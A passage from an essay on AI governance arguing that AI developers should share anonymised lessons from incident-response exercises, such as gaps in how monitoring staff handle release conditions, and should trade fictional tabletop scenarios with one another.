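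Secrecy between companies also means that each has to find shared weaknesses alone. If one developer discovers that its monitoring staff never see release conditions, others probably have the same gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is happening in AI. But full openness isn't the solution either, because publishing an unfixed weakness could help an attacker.

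Companies can share which step failed and how they fixed it while leaving out the product, the partner and the method of attack. A company could write, "Monitoring staff received a relevant alert but didn't know which release condition it affected. We added the conditions to the alert form and tested it on a night shift." Another developer could use this, and an attacker would learn very little from it. CISA did something similar when it kept its scenario private but published a playbook. Companies should publish once the fix has passed its test. If the fix is unfinished, they should still decide what they can safely say within a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days, because otherwise they could easily put off publishing forever.

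An outside body could collect findings from several developers and publish them without names. Because so few developers build the most advanced models, readers might still guess whose finding it was, so the body should wait until it has several similar findings and combine them.

Developers could also exchange the exercises themselves. Chambers and colleagues note that exercises set in invented places are easy for many groups to use, but lose some realism and may need adapting. One developer could send another the voice-product case, set at a fictional company, with an evidence file and an answer sheet. The second developer would add its own approval rules and contact list, and could keep its results private.
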